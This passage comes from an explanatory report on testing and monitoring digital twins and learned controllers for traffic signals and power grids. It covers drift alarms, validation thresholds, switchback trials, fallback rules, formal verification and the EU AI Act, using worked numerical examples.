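The evidence against frequent optimization is weak, however. In a test of the day-50 timings on the same demand, average waits were 224 seconds with repeated optimization and 225 with a single optimization, compared with 219 for the small steps and 249 for the original timings. There was also only one 60-day run per method, and the drivers followed a formula that the researchers chose.

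### Learning from the controller's own data

A twin has to learn what different actions do, but a working controller may always do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a controller gives a road 20 seconds of green plus one second for each waiting car. Each cycle, 15 cars arrive and the green clears one car every two seconds, so the next queue is the current queue plus 15, minus half the green time in seconds. The table compares this formula with two wrong models when 20 cars are waiting.

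| Model of the next queue | Usual green of 40 seconds | Green of 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| queue + 15 − green/2 (true) | 15 | 10 |
| queue/2 + 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 1.5 × queue + 25 − green | 15 | 5 |

All three models fit the controller's data perfectly at every queue length. In the middle one, the length of the green has no effect. More data from the same controller can't distinguish them, because the green never varies independently of the queue. A simulator with realistic physics would exclude the middle model, but a twin that learns its rules from data could easily end up with it.

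The optimizer makes some of the twin's errors permanent. If the twin overestimates a plan, the optimizer will probably choose it, and the plan's poor results in the real city will correct the twin. But the optimizer avoids a good plan that the twin underestimates, so no data arrive to correct that error. After several rounds of retraining, the twin may therefore forecast accurately for the plans in use but too pessimistically for some rejected plans.

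Small deliberate variations can break this loop. Suppose the controller flips a coin each signal cycle to make the green five seconds longer or shorter than usual. If arrivals vary by about four cars from cycle to cycle, 100 cycles, or two and a half hours at 90 seconds each, are enough to estimate that each extra second clears 0.50 cars, give or take 0.08. Variations of one second would need 25 times as many cycles for the same precision. Near the best timing, the added delay per cycle grows with the square of the variation, so the total added delay is about the same either way. The smaller variation spreads that delay over more cycles and is less likely to cause a bad queue.

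Variations of a few seconds measure only local and immediate effects. The city can't use them to predict what a 110-second green would do, and no driver will change route because of one longer green. To measure rerouting, the city would have to keep each variation in place for weeks.

### An alarm for drift

Engineers can often detect drift by comparing the twin's predictions with measurements. A single large error may be chance, so a cumulative-sum alarm adds up errors in one direction. If e is today's error, the running sum S is:

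S today = max(0, S yesterday + e − k)

The allowance k keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. Suppose the twin predicts average delay at a junction, and its daily errors normally have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of four seconds. The engineers set k to two seconds and the alarm threshold to 16. On day 3, a new supermarket opens nearby.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
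| Measured minus predicted delay (seconds) | 1 | −3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 17 |

The alarm sounds on day 8, although no single error exceeds two standard deviations. A second sum with the signs reversed would detect delays shorter than predicted.

With these settings, a lasting shift of four seconds triggers the alarm after about eight days on average. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once every 336 days at each junction. A city with 500 junctions would therefore get about three false alarms every two days, and the staff might start ignoring them. Raising the threshold to 20 seconds reduces this to about one every two days, but detecting a four-second shift then takes about ten days. Real errors tend to persist, for example through a rainy week, which causes more false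 alarms.

A city can instead monitor the traffic itself. Taschin and Tonguz propose counting the five-minute periods in which the number of cars making each turn differs strongly from the training data. This can warn the city before the controller's performance suffers, but their formula counts a period only when the difference is very large. In their test, an average of 28 cars made a given turn in five minutes, and that number would have to reach 80 for the period to count. The method may detect a stadium crowd, but traffic growing by a few percent a year would take decades to reach that threshold.

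More seriously, an alarm based on prediction errors, like any comparison under the current timings, tests the twin only on the plan in use, so the twin can get worse for other plans without any warning. If a builder narrows a back street that hardly anyone uses, today's forecasts stay accurate, but the twin may still list the street's capacity as 600 cars an hour. The city will discover the error only when the optimizer chooses a plan that sends traffic there.

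### Twins that update themselves

Some recent systems try to keep the twin current automatically. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. A bridge closure is sudden, and a growing suburb is gradual. School holidays recur, so a city could keep a separate model for them instead of relearning the pattern every summer. The review describes a design with two copies of the model. One supports live decisions while the other learns from new data, and the updated copy takes over only after it passes validation.

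If a twin recalibrates every night, its errors may stay too small to set off an alarm even while the city changes a great deal. Comparing its parameters with those of an unchanged copy would reveal the change, which is another reason to keep one. If simulated drivers have become much slower since spring, for example, someone should check the street for parked vans.

Changes to the road itself are harder to track, because most simulators import a map once and keep it. *Geo-ORBIT* (2025) detects lanes from the paths of vehicles on camera. To test whether the twin would update, the researchers simulated a lane closure by deleting all vehicles in one lane from the data. The twin removed the lane, and the average delay before simulated vehicles could enter the road rose from 34.1 to 36.2 seconds. The test covered only this one artificial closure, and the researchers leave broader updates to later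 work.

Telecommunications engineers face the same problem with twins of data networks. *Towards a Robust Transport Network With Self-adaptive Network Digital Twin* (2025) combines drift detection with a procedure that makes the twin match the network again.

These methods mostly keep the twin's model of current conditions up to date. *Behavior-Grounded Lane Representation Learning for Multi-Task Traffic Digital Twins* (2026) describes existing traffic twins as mainly observational, focused on matching the current state of the road. After a real lane closure, such a twin could show the new layout within minutes, but it would need days or weeks of data to capture which drivers had changed routes.

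## How should a twin and its controller be tested before and during use?

Most official tests of traffic models compare simulated traffic with counted traffic on an ordinary day. A twin can pass these tests and still mislead an optimizer, so a city also has to test how well the twin predicts changes. The city then has to test the controller on real equipment and real streets.

### The official thresholds

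Traffic engineers commonly judge the match between a model and a counter with the GEH statistic, which carries the initials of its inventor, Geoffrey E. Havers. For a modelled flow M and a counted flow C, both in vehicles per hour:

GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

The current British guideline, in the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling*, is a GEH below 5 in more than 85% of comparisons. If a model has 1,100 vehicles where a counter recorded 1,000, that comparison scores 3.1 and passes, as would any modelled flow from 849 to 1,164. The permitted percentage error falls as traffic rises, from 56% too high at a count of 100 to 8% too high at 4,000, so that a quiet road doesn't fail because of a difference of a few vehicles.

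The Department also accepts flows that meet a simpler criterion, such as an error below 15% on roads with 700 to 2,700 vehicles an hour. For journey times, the guideline is an error of at most 15%, or one minute if that is greater, on more than 85% of routes.

These limits are wide compared with the gains expected from optimizers. In the simplest model of a queue with random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to x / (1 − x), where x is the share of the road's capacity in use. If a road can carry 1,250 vehicles an hour, a flow of 1,000 uses 80% of its capacity and a flow of 1,100 uses 88%. The average wait is 83% longer at the higher flow, which is only 10% greater. A learned controller that cuts travel time by 10%, as in Lemgo, gains less than the error the guideline allows.

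The Department itself warns that meeting the thresholds doesn't guarantee that a model is fit for its purpose, and that a model that misses them may still be usable. It also bars modellers from making significant changes to the trip table just to meet the thresholds, and says they should report a poorer match instead. This rule is sensible because the most flexible calibration method in Li and colleagues' tests matched the counts best but usually recovered the real trips worst.

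In the Department's experience, models that meet the guidelines are robust enough to appraise major schemes. A new bypass may move half the traffic off a road, so a 10% error seldom changes the conclusion of the appraisal. Retiming a signal has a much smaller effect, so appraising it takes a more accurate model.

### Validation for a stated decision

The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) recommends building verification, validation and uncertainty quantification into a twin's design, creation and deployment. Verification checks whether the program correctly solves the equations of the mathematical model. For example, engineers can check that every simulated car that enters a junction either leaves or is still waiting, which would reveal whether the program deletes queueing cars. Validation, described earlier, tests the twin's accuracy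 for a stated use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a prediction may be off, for example by repeating the forecast with every trip table that fits the counts.

The National Academies say more research is needed on how to validate a twin continually, and on how to verify it, validate it and quantify its uncertainty under conditions its data don't cover. An optimizer creates both needs because it keeps proposing plans the city hasn't tried. *The role of computational science in digital twins* (Willcox and Segundo, 2024) summarizes the Academies' report and says that publicity about twins outweighs the evidence of their success.

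A twin can be accurate enough for one decision and useless for another. Two invented twins of the same road illustrate this, with journey times in minutes:

| | Current signal plan | New plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real road | 12.0 | 10.8 | −1.2 |
| Twin A | 10.0 | 9.1 | −0.9 |
| Twin B | 12.0 | 12.5 | +0.5 |

Under the current plan, Twin A's journey times are 17% too low and fail the British guideline, while Twin B's match the real ones perfectly. But Twin B gives the city the wrong answer about whether to adopt the new plan. Twin A gives the right one because its errors are similar for both plans and mostly cancel out in the comparison.

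What the city should validate is therefore the predicted change:

error = [Ĵ(new) − Ĵ(old)] − [J(new) − J(old)]

Before testing the twin, the engineers should write down the decision it will inform, including which plans they are comparing, at which hours, by which measures, and how large a gain would justify the switch. The city can't calculate the error in the twin's predicted change for a plan it has never used, but it can for past changes. If the predictions are typically off by four percentage points, the engineers can't use the twin to decide whether a plan with a predicted gain of three points is worth adopting.

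### From held-back data to a limited trial

The easiest test compares the twin with measurements that the modellers kept out of calibration. They should hold back whole days, because neighbouring hours share the same weather and roadworks, and also some roads, because a model's errors tend to persist on the same road. In Emilia-Romagna, the errors of winter 2020 reappeared almost unchanged in summer 2021, so testing the twin on a new day, but on a road used in calibration, would have revealed little. If a team tries twenty versions of the twin and keeps the one that does best on the held-back days, those days have become calibration data, and its score on them probably overstates its accuracy.

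Predicting the effects of past interventions is a harder test. Engineers set the twin to the street as it was before a bridge closure or an earlier retiming, predict the effect using only data from before the change, and compare the prediction with what was recorded. After a dozen such cases, the city can estimate how much to shrink the effect it predicts next. Few cities have a dozen good cases, though, and past changes were rarely as unusual as the plans an optimizer finds.

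Engineers should then run the winning plan in a second simulator. If the plan saves 14% in the first simulator and 2% in the second, they can look for the feature of the first that produces the gain. Agreement between the two is only modest evidence if both use the same road map and trip table, as the simulators in Sim2Signal did.

All these tests involve only software. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the simulator to the real signal cabinet, the roadside box that switches the lights. The simulator sends the cabinet the same kind of input as road detectors would. The controller requests a light, the cabinet carries out or rejects the request, and the simulated cars respond to the lights the cabinet shows. The cabinet works in real time, so a simulated day takes a day, which is far too slow for a search but suitable for a final check of one policy.

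This test can expose late commands, which worsened DQN's performance more than any other change in Sim2Signal. It can also show when the cabinet's protection overrides the controller, such as by switching all the lights to flashing when two conflicting roads would otherwise both have green. Grid engineers can test a protection relay in the same way, by feeding it simulated voltages and recording when it trips. Such tests might have revealed that some Spanish plants would disconnect at lower voltages than the rules permitted.

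Shadow running comes next, as on Interstate 24. It lets engineers find missing readings, slow servers and illegal commands without any risk to traffic. But a controller that issued an average of three illegal commands every two weeks, at random times, would still have about a 5% chance of issuing none during a two-week test. A clean two-week test is therefore strong evidence only against rates higher than about one illegal command every five days.

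Shadow running also can't show what traffic the new controller would create. If the new controller would let a queue grow to forty cars, the old one still clears the real queue, so the engineers never see how the new one would handle a queue that long.

Testing the controller on real streets takes a limited trial, in which it runs one junction at a quiet hour while an engineer watches. The trial can then extend to peak hours and neighbouring junctions. Each extension needs its own check, because a controller that works well at one junction may be passing its queue to the next signal.

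### Switchback trials

A switchback trial compares the old and new control by running one or the other across the whole area, chosen by coin flip for each block of time. Over many blocks, weather, holidays and roadworks affect both about equally, whereas comparing this month's delays with last month's would mix their effects with the controller's. Switching the whole area together also avoids the problem with comparing two neighbouring junctions, where better signals at one can send more traffic to the other.

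The main weakness of the design is carry-over. When a block begins, the queues left by the previous control are still on the road. The statistician William Cochran first discussed carry-over formally in 1939, according to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025).

In a hypothetical trial, drivers lose 60 seconds each under the old control and 50 under the new one, at every hour of the day. After each switch between the two, queues take 20 minutes to adjust, during which the average delay is 55 seconds. The trial runs around the clock for four weeks.

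| Length of a block | Coin flips | Measured saving, in seconds (true saving: 10) | Data left without the first 20 minutes of each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,344 | 6.7 | 33% |
| 1 hour | 672 | 8.3 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 336 | 9.2 | 83% |
| 1 day | 28 | 9.9 | 99% |

With half-hour blocks, the trial underestimates the saving by a third. Dropping the first 20 minutes of each block, known as a burn-in period, removes this bias but also two thirds of the data. Day-long blocks hardly need a burn-in period, but they leave only 28 random assignments, so a few unusual days can decide the result. Recording millions of cars doesn't solve this problem. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) stresses that many observations are not enough when there are few independent assignments.

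In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) calculated how much burn-in periods improve accuracy in systems where the effects of past conditions fade at a steady rate. In standard designs, the error shrinks with the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error takes a trial eight times as long. Well-chosen burn-in periods reduce that to a little more than four times as long.

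To choose the burn-in, researchers need to know how long carry-over lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes finding this out with a series of specially designed switchbacks. The test in the 2026 paper controls the rate of false alarms even in small trials, provided that researchers have the carry-over duration right and that people don't react to a switch before it happens.

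Burn-in doesn't help with changes that take weeks, such as drivers choosing new routes. In the earlier example of two roads, new signals saved half a minute per trip once drivers had adjusted. If the city alternated the old and new timings every hour, drivers would settle on routes that suit the average of the two, with 1,100 cars on the main road and 900 on the back road. Trips would take 20.33 minutes under the old timings and 19.18 under the new. The trial would show a saving of 1.15 minutes, more than twice the lasting one, because these routes make trips slower under the old timings, and faster under the new, than they would be if either were permanent.

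*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) says switchbacks may be unsuitable under conditions including large carry-over, complex interactions between regions and high switching costs. City traffic can have all three, since coordinated signals need time to resynchronize after each change. To measure rerouting, a city would have to alternate monthly, preferably in several districts on different schedules. This would allow few random assignments, but the test would measure the effect the city cares about.

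### Fallback, approval and stopping rules

Once the controller is in use, the city needs a simpler backup to take over when a sensor fails, a server stops responding or a drift alarm goes off. At a junction, the backup can be a fixed timing plan stored in the cabinet, which needs neither detectors nor a network. The results of Al Rafi and colleagues support switching to it early, because DQN often stopped outperforming a fixed-time signal once the sensors had problems.

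The stored plan needs updating too. If delays under a fixed plan grow by 3% a year, a plan left unchanged for five years causes 16% more delay than a new one. Once the simple controller takes over, it should also run for a minimum time, say 15 minutes. Otherwise a loose sensor connection could make the junction switch repeatedly between controllers.

Fallback is harder on a power grid because the simple controller has to start from whatever state the optimizer left. In the earlier example, the optimizer imports more power than the line could carry after a failure, so a cautious dispatcher who takes over after the failure is too late. The gas plants may need many minutes to replace the imports, while the final collapses in 1996 and 2025 took little more than a minute. The city therefore needs limits that always keep the grid in a state from which the fallback could recover.

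Nobody could review every action, so human approval only makes sense for policies, limits and occasional changes of plan. A reviewer who sees only the twin's forecast has little reason to object, and after two hundred good recommendations in a row, most people will read the next one less carefully. Reviewers are more useful if they also see evidence from outside the twin and are told how far the plan departs from anything the city has tried. To test reviewers' attention, managers can run exercises that include plans known to be bad and count how many the reviewers reject.

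Staff should also write down rules for ending a trial before they see any results. Some harms justify stopping at once, such as a delayed ambulance or a queue that reaches a motorway. The rules should cover pedestrians and anyone else the reward leaves out.

Average delay takes longer to judge. If staff check the data ten times as it accumulates, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 19%. A limit of roughly 1% per check brings it back to 5%. A city might reasonably keep the 5% limit for signs of harm, since stopping a harmless trial does little damage. It should use the stricter limit for signs of success, because a controller that looks good in its first week may only have been lucky.

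### Proofs about a world model

A proof can cover every situation a model allows, including those that don't occur in a test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes basing the safety of AI systems on such proofs. Its approach needs a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings respond; a safety specification, which defines what counts as safe; and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a numerical bound on the risk. This guarantee holds with respect to the world model. ARIA, a British research funding agency, pursued the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme under David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the paper. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper" that would check other AI systems' actions against a world model.

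The junction from the first example, with its old rules as the world model, is small enough for a proof by hand. In each six-second step, one car arrives on each road and a green light clears up to three cars. Switching the green to the other road takes one step. The controller gives each road four steps of green in turn, so a full cycle takes ten steps, or one minute. The specification limits each queue to 20 cars, because a longer one would block the next junction.

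Each road's queue grows by six cars during the six steps of the cycle without a green light. During the four green steps, it shrinks by two cars per step, or eight in total, unless it empties first. A queue of 8 to 20 cars at the start of one green phase is therefore at least two cars shorter at the start of the next, while a smaller queue empties and grows back to six. This proves that a queue of at most 20 cars at the start of a green phase never exceeds 20.

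Then it rains, and a green light clears only two cars per step. In each cycle, the queue now shrinks by four cars and grows by six. A queue of six cars at the start of the rain passes 20 after eight minutes and blocks the next junction. The proof is still valid for its world model, but that model didn't include rain.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes making the world model cautious where that is feasible, so that it allows for more than engineers expect to happen. Too much caution can rule out every timing plan. If the model allows for green lights that clear only two cars per step, no plan passes, because the two roads together bring two cars per step and every switch wastes time. If the engineers can justify a minimum of 2.5 cars, a plan with five green steps for each road passes. They would need measurements in wet weather to know whether 2.5 is right, because a proof cannot establish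 that.

Sceptics can fairly object that the method moves uncertainty from the plan to the model without reducing it. The specification can also have gaps. The one above doesn't limit how long pedestrians wait, so a verified controller could leave them on red forever. Grid engineers' N-1 studies provide a less formal version of such guarantees. In 1996, a correct proof based on the standard model of the western grid would have certified the grid shortly before it collapsed.

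Proponents of proof reasonably reply that every forecast depends on a model, and that a proof at least forces engineers to state their assumptions. The junction's computer can count how many cars each green clears and switch to a fallback as soon as the number drops below 2.5. A proof also rules out exploits within the model, however hard the optimizer searches, whereas tests may miss the one it finds. Some specifications hardly depend on the city. To prove that two conflicting roads never get green together, engineers need an accurate model of the signal cabinet but no model of the drivers.

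That last reply indicates that proofs are most useful for rules about the equipment, less useful for queues, and least useful for anything that depends on how people will respond to a plan. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes a similar view of AI in general. It describes formal verification as a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but says the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about the most advanced systems. A signal policy is far smaller than those systems, so it may be possible to verify the policy itself, but the city around it is harder to model.

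### Legal duties in late 2026

No general law appears to require this whole sequence of tests. The British government expects projects that need its approval to follow the Department for Transport's *Transport analysis guidance*, which includes the GEH thresholds. It recommends the guidance as best practice for other projects. But the guidance is about appraising projects, and a council that buys a learned signal controller may never have to apply it.

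The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, and design them so that people can override or stop them. The Act also requires these systems to be robust, and lists backup plans as one way to achieve this.

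As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to traffic and power systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. The rules for critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Rules for AI built into certain regulated products follow in August 2028. By October, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers providers' quality management. Europe therefore has no official standard yet for how accurate or robust a traffic controller must be.

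The scope of the duties is also unsettled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treats a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a platform that only analyses traffic flow. The duties apply only if a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate law, so the same controller could be covered in one city but not in another.

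The Commission would also consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm, so a controller backed by a rule unit like Lemgo's might fall outside the category. However, the draft lists gridlock and obstructed emergency services among the dangers of a traffic-control system, and a unit that blocks conflicting green lights does not prevent either of them.

Most forecasting tools fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's list of examples excludes a system that predicts grid imbalances because its link to harm is indirect, though the Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. By that reasoning, many twins that only advise people would be exempt, even though the faulty grid model of 1996 was also only advisory.

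The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026, before the July amendment, and appears not to have finished them, so the final version may classify some systems differently. Under the amended Act, a system used solely to optimize performance is not a safety component if it doesn't affect safety, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, whatever its purpose. A provider therefore can't avoid the duties simply by describing a signal controller as a tool for reducing delay.

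The Act also lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, under a written plan and normally for no more than six months. Six months is long enough to measure delays in a switchback trial but too short to measure a change in crashes at a few junctions.

One of the most important tests of a twin is to compare it with the recorded behaviour of the real system. North American grid planners already have to do this with their models at least once every 24 months under the reliability standard MOD-033. The comparison must include the grid's response to a disturbance if one has occurred.
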